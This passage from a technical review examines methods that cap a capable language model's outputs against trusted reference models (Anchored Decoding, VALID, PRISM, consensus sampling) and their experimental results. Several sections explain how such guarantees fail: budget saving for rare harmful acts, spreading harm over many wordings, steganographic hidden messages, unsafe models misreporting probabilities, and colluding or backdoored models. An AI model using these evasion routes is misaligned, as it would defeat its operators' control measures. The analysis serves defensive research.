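| k = 0.1 | 20 | 13% | 1.6 | 3.14 | 0.10 |
| k = 0.5 | 100 | 63% | 1.7 | 3.52 | 0.24 |
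| k = 1.5 | 300 | none | 1.7 | 3.86 | 0.48 |
| k = 5 | 1,000 | none | 3.5 | 4.02 | 0.53 |
| k = 20 | 4,000 | none | 10.6 | 4.05 | 0.54 |
| Risky model alone | no limit | none | 10.7 | 4.04 | 0.52 |

At k = 1.5, the combination copied only slightly more than the safe model and kept most of the risky model's quality, although the guarantee no longer held. It also solved 49% of a set of programming problems, compared with 51% for the risky model and 2% for the safe one. Given the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the combination generated a new continuation at k = 10 but reproduced part of the original at k = 15.

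The researchers compared the best quality each method achieved while removing at least 75% of the risky model's excess copying over the safe model. Anchored Decoding did best on all six model pairs. On the pair in the table, it scored 4.02 for fluency and 0.53 for accuracy. The closest competitor, TokenSwap, scored 3.77 and 0.44. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the smaller model. Instructing the model not to output copyrighted text hardly reduced copying.

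The token-level version ran about 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone, since the safe model is small. The byte-level version was 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, mostly because of the prefix debt. Without the debt, the first byte took 0.19 seconds and the slowdown was 1.2 times.

The method works in practice even at budgets that give no guarantee, because copying uses a lot of the budget throughout a passage. The safe model was not trained on the text, so copying uses about 3.2 nats per token on average, and an allowance of 1.5 nats per token runs out. Vijayavallabh tested nine pairs of safe and memorising models and found that copying began when k was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the safe model's average −ln ρ per token.

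### The price of a rare act

An earlier forum post, *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, proposed almost the same arrangement for AI safety. It would blend the probabilities of a powerful model of unknown safety with those of a weaker model known to be harmless, staying within a KL budget. If the budget ran out, the weaker model would continue alone. The post derives its bound on the probability of catastrophe from the data-processing inequality and notes that the bound is weak.

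The post also reports a toy experiment in which one small model learned to predict a sequence and another learned by reinforcement learning to earn a reward between 0 and 5. The author calculated the highest average reward achievable at each divergence from the first model. That maximum levelled off well below what the second model earned, because the predictor was confidently wrong about the rewarded task. With an untrained network as the reference, the reward could approach its maximum, although the trained predictor allowed more reward at small divergences.

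A commenter objected that, because divergence is logarithmic, even tiny probabilities can be greatly amplified with little divergence. If the harmless model would stab someone with a probability of one in a trillion, the powerful model can do it with certainty using a divergence of ln(10¹²), or about 27.6 nats.

Anchored Decoding's carry-over rule makes this easy to exploit. Suppose k is 1.5, there is no prefix debt, and the risky model matches the safe model's distribution exactly for 18 tokens. By the 19th token it has an allowance of 28.5 nats, enough to always choose a token to which the safe model gives a probability of one in a trillion. The ratio-cap version has the same problem, because it would let the token's probability rise by a factor of up to e^28.5, which is more than a trillion. Without carry-over, the ratio cap would limit that token's probability to about 4.5 in a trillion,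 but the KL version would still let it reach about 6%. A model trying to cause harm might save up its budget in this way, although a model that has only memorised novels doesn't.

The commenter suggested restricting the powerful model to the harmless model's most likely actions, up to a total probability of 98%, to prevent it from ever taking an action with a probability below 1%. This works only if a few actions make up most of the harmless model's probability. If the harmless model has 200 possible actions with a probability of 0.5% each, 196 of them stay available, and the powerful model can choose a deadly one every time.

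### From copied passages to harmful acts

He and colleagues suggest using Anchored Decoding wherever a trusted model should restrain a more capable one, but they tested it only on copying. Harmful responses can use much less of the divergence budget than copied passages, since the risky model may need to supply only an opening such as "Sure", which the safe model then continues without using any more of the budget.

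The budget would also have to be far smaller. If the safe model's risk is 10⁻⁹, keeping the combination's risk to at most one in a million requires capping the ratio at 1,000, which gives a budget of 6.9 nats for the whole response. Vijayavallabh found that imitating the risky model on ordinary prompts used about 0.86 nats per token, so 6.9 nats would last about eight tokens.

The budget limits each response separately. Aloni Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-free models can reveal their whole training set over many queries, however small k is. Suppose the safe model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and another model outputs the correct value of one bit of a secret text 55% of the time. Its likelihood ratio to the safe model never exceeds 1.1, but a user who asks 1,000 times and takes the majority answer gets that bit right 99.9% of the time.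 Someone could similarly piece together a dangerous procedure from many responses that each look harmless.

### A weak or unsafe reference

A weak safe model makes the budget harder to use well, because much of its divergence from the risky model reflects differences in ordinary knowledge. At k = 0.1, a generated biography of the South Korean singer IU described her as an American man, as the safe model's own version did. At k = 1, it correctly described her as a South Korean woman. He et al. found that as k rose, accuracy improved more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones.

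A larger budget restores such knowledge, but the blending rule does not separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. At k = 1.5, the combination solved programming problems that TinyComma almost never solves alone. The same budget could let it write malicious programs that TinyComma cannot write alone.

Vijayavallabh proposes using a small budget for best-of-n sampling from the safe model. Choosing among 64 complete responses uses at most 4.2 nats, whatever their length, and limits the probability of copying the typical stretch to about 10⁻⁶⁸. In the main comparison, a language model judged the selected responses clearly better than single responses from the safe model, while Anchored Decoding at k = 0.5 did not measurably improve on them. With He and colleagues' sampling settings and a smaller risky model, the two methods improved on the safe model by about the same amount. But selection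 can return only what the safe model can write. It answered 19% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 62% for Anchored Decoding at k = 20, which is in effect the risky model. Generating the 64 responses on a server running only the safe model also took about 22 times as much computing time as generating one response with Anchored Decoding.

Every bound is relative to the reference, so if the reference is unsafe, the bounded model can be too. Vijayavallabh deliberately trained some reference models on protected passages, and best-of-64 with a hostile scoring function then copied up to seven times as often as the reference did. Checking a reference beforehand is difficult because its behaviour depends on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B copied nothing when given the first 14 tokens of protected passages, but copied from 31 of 50 when given 150 tokens.

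For harmful acts there is also no simple equivalent of leaving a book out of the training data. Openly licensed text can contain dangerous information, and a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful plan. TinyComma and Comma 7B are base models with no training to refuse requests, so their clean record on copying is little evidence of how they would respond to a dangerous request. Even models that do refuse such requests often have a risk of harmful output far above 10⁻⁹, as repeated sampling of Llama-3.1-8B showed. If the reference responds harmfully once in 10,000 times, a budget of 9.2 nats already permits harm every time, and the smallest budget He and colleagues tested was 20 nats.

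## VALID: a reference model that never sees the prompt

In Anchored Decoding, both models see the prompt, so a user who pastes in a dangerous text can get the safe model to repeat it. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) avoids this by hiding the prompt from the reference model. Its method, VALID (Verified Adversarial LLM Output via Iterative Dismissal), is for chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. VALID limits the probability of each off-topic response, whatever the user types. But there are so many possible off-topic responses that a chatbot can stay within every limit and still go off topic every time.

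### How VALID chooses a response

VALID combines a capable general model, L, with a small guide model, G, which serves as the reference policy. The developer trains G from scratch on text from the intended domain, so a medical guide has never seen advice on tax fraud. For each prompt x, VALID does the following:

1. Draw a response y from L, and count its tokens, N.
2. Compute log₂(L(y|x)/G(y)). L's probability depends on the prompt, but G's does not.
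3. Return y if the result is at most kN, where k is an allowance in bits per token.
4. Otherwise draw again, and abstain after T failed draws.

In an example from Emde and colleagues, L gives every token a probability of 0.1 in both an on-topic and an off-topic response. The guide gives each token 0.05 in the on-topic response and 0.01 in the off-topic one. The log-ratios are 1 and 3.3 bits per token, so any k between those values separates the two responses.

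The allowance grows with length because the log-ratio also grows with length, even for good responses. In the example, each token doubles the ratio of the on-topic response's probability under L to its probability under G, so a fixed cap of 1,000 on that ratio would accept at most nine tokens.

### A bound for every prompt

Let M be the policy that results from this procedure. On any single draw, a response y that fails the test has no chance of being returned. If it passes, the chance of drawing it is L(y|x), which the test guarantees is at most 2^(kN)·G(y). There are at most T draws, so

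M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·T·G(y).

The right-hand side does not depend on the prompt, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. With k = 2 and T = 1, the bound for a ten-token off-topic response from the example is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

If an attacker makes L certain to write that response, the likelihood ratio rises to 10²⁰ and VALID rejects the response. To get it accepted, the attacker must find a prompt after which L writes it with a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁴. Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". VALID might reject the sentence after a request to repeat it, but accept it after a vague question about which animal drinks milk, because L is less likely to produce those exact words.

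They define an atomic certificate as an upper limit on one response's probability that holds for every prompt. A domain certificate at level ε means that every response in a forbidden set has an atomic certificate of ε or less. The forbidden set need not contain everything off topic. They would leave out "The sky is blue" repeated three times, because it is harmless and no attacker wants it, but might include love poems, because people who use a medical chatbot to write poetry increase its owner's costs.

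### Experiments in three domains

Emde and colleagues tested VALID with three pairs of models.

| Domain | General model L | Parameters in guide G | Off-topic test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 34 million | Film reviews and the Bible, among others |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109 million | Other newsgroup topics, plus the texts above |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | General-knowledge questions and answers |

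They set T to 1 and chose k so that VALID rejected 10% of on-topic texts. In all three domains, 95% of the off-topic texts then had an atomic certificate below 10⁻¹⁰.

That figure is less impressive because any long text is improbable. The responses in the first two domains were 128 tokens long. Even if a model gives each token a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 3×10⁻³⁹.

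The paper's constriction ratio is more informative. It divides L's probability of a response after an ordinary prompt by the response's atomic certificate. With T = 1, VALID rejects the response after that prompt if the ratio is above 1, and the ratio is the factor by which an attacker would have to lower L's probability of the response before VALID accepted it. For the medical chatbot, the median ratio was about 10²⁴, and 99% of off-topic texts had a ratio above 10⁶. The best separation came at k = 5.35, where VALID rejected 99% of off-topic texts and 1% of medical ones.

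Those texts came from existing datasets. VALID did worse on off-topic responses that L generated. With k again set to reject 10% of on-topic responses, at least 10% of the off-topic ones had a constriction ratio of 10⁻⁸ or less, so VALID would have returned them.

Emde and colleagues measured the loss of usefulness on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. L had to choose the correct short answer, and VALID had to accept the longer written answer supplied with the question. L alone scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a domain certificate of 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with one of 10⁻¹⁰.

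VALID did much worse on medical questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. It scored 37.1% at ε = 1, which guarantees nothing, and 14.1% at ε = 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute the low scores to how these questions differ from the guide's training text, and expect that training the guide on similar questions would help.

More draws reduce refusals. Going from one draw to five roughly halved the false rejection rate when k was above 2, and it weakens the certificate by at most a factor of five. If each draw had the same 10% chance of rejection on every prompt, five draws would cut the rate to one in 100,000. The actual improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the false rejections are concentrated on particular prompts.

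### One response or the whole harmful set

The project page, *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), describes a domain certificate as a limit on the probability that a model gives an output outside its domain. The formal definition is much weaker because it limits the probability of each forbidden response separately.

Emde and colleagues recommend a certificate of about 10⁻⁹ for an example chatbot that handles ten requests a second and whose owner can tolerate one forbidden response a year. The chatbot receives about 315 million requests a year, so any single forbidden response would appear at most about once every three years. But if the forbidden set contains a million responses, the certificate allows up to 315,000 forbidden responses a year. With a billion, it allows one on every request.

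A much simpler rule shows that a domain certificate can mean little. Suppose a chatbot has no guide and returns a response only if L gives it a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰. This chatbot has a domain certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ for every prompt and every possible forbidden set. Yet it would return most long responses, harmful or not, because a typical 200-token response has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶ even with a branching factor of 1.2.

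Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the atomic certificates would give a bound on the whole set. They consider this impractical because the number of forbidden responses grows exponentially with length and nobody can describe the set precisely. They therefore use the largest atomic certificate in the set, which they estimate from a finite sample of off-topic responses. The certificates of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰ in the PubMedQA test cover only the responses in that sample. (With BEAVER, Wadhwa and colleagues make the opposite trade, bounding the whole set but only for one prompt at a time.)

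### How little probability the guide can give to harm

Although nobody can list the harmful responses, the sum of their bounds has a simple form. Let U be the set of harmful responses that are N tokens long, and let G(U) be their total probability under the guide. Adding up the atomic certificates gives

M(U|x) ≤ 2^(kN)·T·G(U).

This is an ordinary ratio cap of 2^(kN)·T, with the guide's own risk, G(U), in place of q. The cap is enormous at the values of k that work well in practice. With k = 5.35 and T = 1, it is about 1.6×10³² for 20 tokens and 10³²² for 200 tokens. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about 200-token responses unless G(U) is below 10⁻³²², and limiting the risk to one in a million requires G(U) to be below 10⁻³²⁸.

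A guide is very unlikely to meet this condition. It would have to give the continuations that keep the response harmful a total probability of less than 2.5% per token on average. Even a model trained only on medical text will often give more than that to common words such as "the" and "of", which fit into almost any text. A harmful response can also begin harmlessly. If the first 150 tokens are ordinary medical text, to which the guide gives high probability, all of the improbability has to come from the last 50. With a 1% chance of staying harmful at each of those 50 tokens, G(U) is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, far above the 10⁻³²² that the bound requires.

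Lowering k helps, but not enough. At k = 1, G(U) would still have to be below about 10⁻⁶⁰ for 200 tokens. A cap of 1,000 over 200 tokens would require a k of about 0.05. In the example from Emde and colleagues, even the on-topic response has a log-ratio of 1 bit per token, so VALID would reject it at that k.

The weak bound on the set also reflects a real way for VALID to fail. Suppose the guide gives each token of a harmful 200-token response a probability of 0.01, or 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ for the whole response. At k = 5.35, each such response has an atomic certificate of about 10⁻⁷⁸. Suppose also that an attacker's prompt makes L choose evenly among 10⁷⁸ harmful responses of this kind. Each has a likelihood ratio of 10³²², just within the limit, so VALID returns whatever L writes. The chatbot then responds harmfully every time, even though the probability of each response stays within its certificate.

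Choosing among 10⁷⁸ responses requires about 2.5 equally likely options per token. Many aligned models' outputs vary less than that, so the attacker would have to make L both harmful and unusually varied, perhaps by asking for random wording. With a single harmful response, the attacker also had to make L less likely to cause harm. That is no longer necessary, because spreading the harm over many wordings makes each one rare enough.

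Atomic certificates are much more useful when the forbidden set is small. Suppose a chatbot must not reveal a particular 200-token document, and a million near-copies would count as revealing it. If each near-copy has a certificate of 10⁻⁷⁸, the total risk is at most 10⁻⁷². Instructions for causing harm have too many possible wordings for this to work.

### Limitations and replies

Because the guide never sees the prompt, it can't be used to check whether a response answers the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that says "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. The same words would be correct for a question about tax returns, so VALID may accept them. They suggest training L to repeat the subject of the question in its response, so that the word "shower" would lower the probability the guide assigns to it. This would help with ordinary mistakes, but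 an attacker could ask L to leave the subject out.

A small guide also captures little of a text's meaning and may not distinguish a sentence from its opposite. A medical guide, for example, might assign a dangerous dose as high a probability as a safe one. Emde and colleagues therefore think VALID can keep a model on topic but probably cannot align it with human values. They argue that a guide can still be useful if it only separates on-topic from off-topic text, and L supplies the ability to answer questions. In a toy task with strings of characters, a small model trained only on the intended task wrote valid sequences 60–67% of the time, compared with 91–93% for a general model.

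An attacker might also ask L to begin its response with a string to which the guide assigns high probability, and then to explain how to build a bomb. Emde and colleagues reply that the attacker sees only whether VALID accepts a response, not the guide's probabilities. They add that a guide trained on no text about bombs is extremely unlikely to produce useful instructions. This second point is weaker than it sounds, because L writes the response and the guide only scores it.

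The test also averages over the whole response, so harmless text can leave a larger allowance for harmful text. With k = 5.35, a 150-token response has an allowance of about 800 bits. If the first 100 tokens are medical text that uses 1 bit each, the remaining 50 can use 14 bits each, so each can be up to 16,000 times as likely under L as under the guide. The atomic certificate still holds, but the medical opening makes it much looser than it would be for the last 50 tokens alone.

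Training the medical guide took about two hours on eight H100 processors, and running it takes little computation compared with running L. Repeated drawing adds the most computation and can multiply the amount needed for a response by up to T. A guide with 27 million parameters did clearly worse than one with 184 million, while one with 60 million gave mixed results.

VALID protects a service only if its operator controls both models. Anyone who can download a model's weights can run the model without VALID, a limitation that Wadhwa and colleagues point out for filters in general.

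### Pretrained guides

*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests VALID on a wider range of off-topic text and proposes a method called PRISM to replace its guide. PRISM starts from Llama-3.2-1B, which is already pretrained on general text, and trains it on 20,000 medical responses and 20,000 off-topic ones. One version, PRISM-GA, raises the guide's probability for the medical responses and lowers it for the off-topic ones. Another, PRISM-BC, replaces the probability with a score from a classifier that separates the two kinds of response.

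| Method | PubMedQA score with no certificate | ε = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| VALID, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

Both tests of VALID used a guide trained on the full medical dataset. The broader off-topic sample probably explains much of the drop in VALID's score. A domain certificate depends on the worst response in the sample, so adding more varied responses can make it harder to obtain but never easier. On a separate collection of real conversations with chatbots, VALID had to reject more than half of the valid medical responses to obtain any certificate below 1.

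Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that VALID makes more mistakes when L writes the responses. It rejected about 90% of the off-topic ones and 9% of the medical ones. When they disguised 100 arithmetic problems as medical stories, VALID rejected 86% of them, but also 17% of genuine medical responses. PRISM-BC made no errors on that test.

Subtle falsehoods were harder for every method. Zhang and colleagues reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a language model write convincing explanations for the false answers. They measured how well each method ranked true answers above false ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. VALID scored 0.80, Llama-3.2-1B without further training scored 0.84, and PRISM-BC scored 0.92.

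PRISM improves detection, but its certificates still apply to single responses, and its guides still do not take the prompt as input. For VALID, Zhang and colleagues chose values of k from 3.6 to 8.4, and even the lowest would require G(U) to be below about 10⁻²¹⁷ for 200-token responses. PRISM-GA gives off-topic text far less probability than VALID's guide does, but it can need a far larger k. On a test with mathematics questions, k was 149, which would require G(U) to be below about 10⁻⁸⁹⁸³. For PRISM-BC, G(U) is not a probability, because a classifier's scores do not have to add up to one over all possible responses.

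## Consensus sampling: when no single model is trusted

Anchored Decoding and VALID both depend on one reference model that the developer trusts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces that model with a group of models. Some of them must be safe, but nobody needs to know which. The method compares the probabilities that all the models assign to a response and abstains when there is too little agreement.

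Consensus sampling was designed for harms that nobody can find by inspecting a response. A long program can contain a vulnerability that is provably hard to detect, and steganography can hide a message in an image without visibly changing it. The probabilities that models assign to a response can still reveal the problem, because a model that hides a message in an image is far more likely to produce that exact image than an ordinary model is.

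### How the sampler works

Consensus sampling takes k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of rounds, R. For each prompt it does the following:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this response.
3. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k, and return the response with a probability equal to the result.
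4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R failed rounds.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. One model assigns a harmful response a probability of 0.5, and the other two assign it 0.001 each. The mean of the two smallest probabilities is 0.001 and the mean of all three is 0.167, so the sampler accepts the response 0.6% of the time when it comes up. The response comes up in 16.7% of rounds, so the chance of returning it in any one round is 0.167 × 0.006, or 0.001, which is exactly the probability the two safe models assign it. If the three models assigned a harmless response probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, the sampler would accept it 90% of the time when it came up.

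The chance of returning a harmful response depends on s, the assumed number of safe models. If two of the three models gave the harmful response a probability of 0.5, the mean of the two smallest probabilities would be about 0.25, and the sampler would return the response in about a quarter of rounds. Setting s to 1 would lower that chance to 0.001, but the sampler would also reject more harmless responses.

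### The bound on risk

Let f(y) be the mean of all k probabilities for a response y, and g(y) the mean of the s smallest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y).

Now take any group of s models. The mean of the s smallest probabilities cannot exceed the mean over this group. Adding up over the harmful set U gives

chance of a harmful response in one round = Σ g(y) ≤ average risk of the group.

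There are at most R rounds, so the sampler's risk is at most R times the average risk of any group of s models, including the s with the lowest risk. Kalai and colleagues call this property R-robustness. As with a ratio cap, the proof uses no property of U, so nobody has to define harm in advance.

R-robustness is a ratio cap of R, measured against the average of whichever s models are safe. The cap applies to the whole response, regardless of its length. If the safe models have an average risk of 10⁻⁹ and R is 10, the sampler's risk is at most 10⁻⁸. At a million such prompts a day, that is at most one harmful response every hundred days on average.

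### Abstention and overlap

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all responses y, which is the probability that one round returns a response. The R rounds are independent and identical, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ.

Z depends on the overlap between the safe models. The overlap is the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives that response. Identical models have an overlap of 1, and models with no response in common have an overlap of 0. For two models, the overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance between them.

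If two of three models are safe, the second-smallest probability for any response is at least the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities, whatever probability the third model assigns. Z is therefore at least half the overlap. If the overlap is 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1, and the sampler abstains at most 35% of the time with R = 10 and at most 1% with R = 44.

Kalai and colleagues prove a similar limit on abstention when more than half of the models are safe. Without a safe majority, unsafe models can make the sampler abstain every time. With two models and s = 1, for instance, the sampler always abstains if the unsafe model gives zero probability to everything the safe one might write. The bound on risk still holds in that case.

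Raising R reduces safety less than the bound alone would imply. When the sampler returns an output, it returns y with probability g(y)/Z, so its risk is at most 1/Z times the safe models' average risk. If Z = 0.1, this factor is 10, whether R is 44 or 1,000. R matters most when the overlap is small or unknown.

No sampler that always responds can guarantee a factor below 1/Z without knowing which models are safe. Any distribution other than g/Z gives some response y a probability above g(y)/Z. The s models that assign y the lowest probability might be the safe ones, and y might be harmful, in which case the risk exceeds 1/Z times their average risk. Abstaining more often lowers the factor in proportion to the response rate. Consensus sampling therefore achieves the best possible tradeoff between abstention and guaranteed risk at every setting of R.

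With two models and s = 1, the sampler follows the rule that Vyas and colleagues used for near access-freeness.

### How much a response can hide

The same bound limits hidden messages. Kalai and colleagues show that the sampler's output has the same distribution as if R candidates were drawn from the safe models alone, and the unsafe models could only choose which candidate to return or choose to abstain. They have R + 1 options, so their choice conveys at most log₂(R + 1) bits per response, or about 2.3 bits when R = 4.

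Someone who asks repeatedly can collect more information. A 20-digit credit card number contains about 67 bits, so at 2.3 bits per response, 29 responses could be enough to reveal it.

### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the sampler on strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose zero or one with equal probability for each bit, and the other chose one 52% of the time. An unsafe source fixed up to 16 of the bits, at positions determined by a secret key, to spell out a message. They ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length and R, with R from 1 to 5. Longer messages appeared in the output less often, because the safe sources rarely produced them by chance, and abstentions fell as R rose. For a 16-bit message, the formulas give an abstention rate of 56% at R = 1. At R = 5, the rate is 6% and the message appears about once in 30,000 attempts. A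 one-bit message appears about half the time even in the safe sources' strings, so the sampler does little to block it.

The image test used Janus-Pro-7B, an open-weight model that generates images as sequences of tokens. Two sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third hid a fictitious card number in each image it produced, and a decoder could recover the number from all 150. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1, 23% at R = 2, 10% at R = 3 and none at R = 4.

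Kalai and colleagues call this a sanity check. With so few prompts, the true rate of steganographic images could be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely, unlike models from different developers.

The test also gave the sampler the unsafe source's true probabilities, including a probability of 1 for the one image it would produce. If that source had reported the ordinary model's probabilities instead, the three sources would have appeared to agree on every image, and a third of the returned images would have contained a card number. Operators therefore need to compute the probabilities themselves and control the sampling.

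### Why long text is hard

Each language model puts nearly all its probability on a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Independently trained models may favour different responses, even when those responses differ only in wording.

Suppose two safe models choose between two synonyms at each of 200 positions. One chooses the first synonym 60% of the time and the other chooses it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 at a single position but only about 0.004 over the whole response. With a third, unsafe model in the group, the sampler could need about 320 rounds for a 50% chance of returning a response. With 400 positions, it could need about 26,000. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) gives a general theorem of this kind, showing that the total variation distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially as more independent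 pieces of text are joined.

The parts of a real text depend on each other. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good model tends to keep to a convention, such as a style of punctuation, once a response has started using it. Two models that differ only in how often they start with each style would therefore lose overlap only at the first use of a style, not at each later use. But Vyas and colleagues found little overlap on long text even between models trained in the same way.

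Measuring a small overlap is difficult too. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that estimating the distance between two models to within ε takes on the order of n/ε² queries for responses of n tokens, if each query returns exact token probabilities. For 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, that is about two million queries, and the estimate still could not distinguish an overlap of 0.004 from none. The paper also notes that the same model weights can produce different distributions when run on different software, so even copies of one model may not overlap completely.

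*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini et al., 2026) tested consensus sampling on four fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All four were trained to classify short user requests, and each was also trained on either good or bad medical advice. The sampler could run up to 20 rounds per request.

| Versions trained on bad advice | s | Medical responses returned | Harmful medical responses | Classifications returned |
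|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 1 | 2 of 80 | 0 | 326 of 360 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 | 1 of 80 | 0 | 321 of 360 |
| 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 of 80 | 0 | 325 of 360 |
| 1 of 4 | 3 | 78 of 80 | 1 | 360 of 360 |

With s = 1, the sampler handled short, structured outputs well and almost never returned free text. The model versions shared a base model and had trained on the same medical questions, so models from different developers would probably overlap even less.

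Assuming three safe versions made the sampler usable, but the guarantee became very weak. The versions trained on good advice still gave harmful advice about 4% of the time, and multiplying that rate by 20 rounds gives a limit of 83% on the sampler's rate of harmful advice. The observed rate was far lower, at one in 80.

Narang and colleagues instead look for agreement at every token. Their simplest rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any version gives it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With this rule, the system answered every request, but 10–16% of its medical responses were harmful. Another rule uses the original model's probability wherever the versions disagree about whether to raise or lower it, which reduced harmful responses to 4–5%. Individual versions trained on bad advice gave harmful responses 49–58% of the time.

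Rescaling at every token removes the cap on the whole response. If the versions overlap by 0.9 at each step, the simplest rule allows a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 billion over 200 tokens, the same as top-p sampling at 0.9.

### Making models overlap more

Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards a common distribution. For example, several large models could each write a short hint for the same small model, which would then write the response. The small model is too weak to hide messages or vulnerabilities in it. The large models could also check whether the response is valid. Another option is to train the large models to stay close to the small one.

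Kalai and colleagues also describe a way to accept more responses without increasing overlap. It multiplies the acceptance probability by 2ᴸ, up to 1, and raises the cap from R to 2ᴸR. With L = 10 and R = 10, the cap is 10,240, so a safe risk of 10⁻⁹ gives a limit of about 10⁻⁵. They argue that an attacker who doesn't know the safe models' distributions may be unable to exploit most of this allowance, but they do not prove it.

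Making the models more alike increases their overlap and reduces abstention, but it may also give them the same faults. Using several models offers protection because models that different groups train in different ways are more likely to fail independently.

### Shared failures and repeated use

If all the models respond harmfully to a prompt, consensus sampling will too. Agreement can also be poor evidence that an answer is correct. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined a system in which several models reach a joint answer to medical questions over several rounds. On one set of exam questions, the level of final agreement scored 0.512 at separating correct from incorrect joint answers, where 0.5 is chance. Evidence about how the agreement had formed scored 0.696. The models in consensus sampling do not influence each other, but they can still learn the same mistakes if they are trained on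 similar text.

Jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety training, often work on many models. In a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), Adam Kalai gave the example of models on which a jailbreak has a 5% chance of working. Multiplying that by ten gives a limit of 50%, which is hardly useful. He expects the method to help more with harms that a safe model would almost never cause, such as planted vulnerabilities.

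Consensus sampling may also work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. An attacker would need to plant the same trigger in more than k − s of the models, which means at least three when k = 5 and s = 3.

The guarantee covers one response at a time, but harmful responses and leaked information can accumulate over repeated calls, and some harms arise only from a combination of responses. Kalai and colleagues also exclude social harms such as unequal treatment of groups, because these depend on patterns across many responses. They offer no method for training safe models or for establishing how many of the k models are safe.

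### Reliable Consensus Sampling

Because consensus sampling often abstains, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), by Cui, Fu and colleagues, introduces Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant that always responds. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it selects up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the candidate with the highest total.

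The bound on risk gains a second term:

p ≤ R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)ᴿ × (chance that the final step returns a harmful response).

The second term depends on (1 − Z)ᴿ, which is the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling. Cui and colleagues treat this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows, but the abstention rate was 72–83% in their own experiments. When the final step is used that often, the bound guarantees little unless that step is safe.

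Reliable Consensus Sampling can be less safe than picking a model at random. Suppose there are three models with s = 2 and R = 2, the two safe models never produce the same response, and the unsafe model always produces the same harmful one. Ordinary consensus sampling abstains every time. Reliable Consensus Sampling keeps the candidates from both rounds and returns the one with the highest probability under any single model. The unsafe model assigns its response probability 1, so the algorithm returns that response whenever it is drawn in either round, which happens 56% of the time. Picking a model at random would return it 33% of the time.

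In their experiments, Cui and colleagues built the safe models' distributions from three Qwen models' outputs on tests of harmful requests, then altered those distributions to simulate unsafe models. They counted a run as safe if the final response came from a safe model, without judging its content, and counted abstentions as failures. The table separates abstentions from responses from unsafe models.

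| Unsafe models | Consensus sampling: from a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model | Reliable version: from a safe model | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% | 82.9% | 17.1% |
| Half | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| Working together | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% | 67.9% | 32.1% |

The reliable version returned far more responses from safe models than ordinary consensus sampling did, but it also returned about twice as many from unsafe models in two of the three settings and over 50% more in the third. If abstaining is harmless, ordinary consensus sampling was safer in all three settings, but only because it abstained. When the unsafe models worked together, they produced more than nine in ten of the responses that ordinary consensus sampling returned.

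Cui and colleagues also add a feedback step for prompts that resemble earlier ones. If someone later finds that a response was harmful, the system excludes the model that gave that response the highest probability. This step identified unsafe models with about 90% accuracy. However, it works only for harms that someone eventually recognises, whereas Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for harms that may never be discovered.

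## Conformal policy control: setting the cap from data

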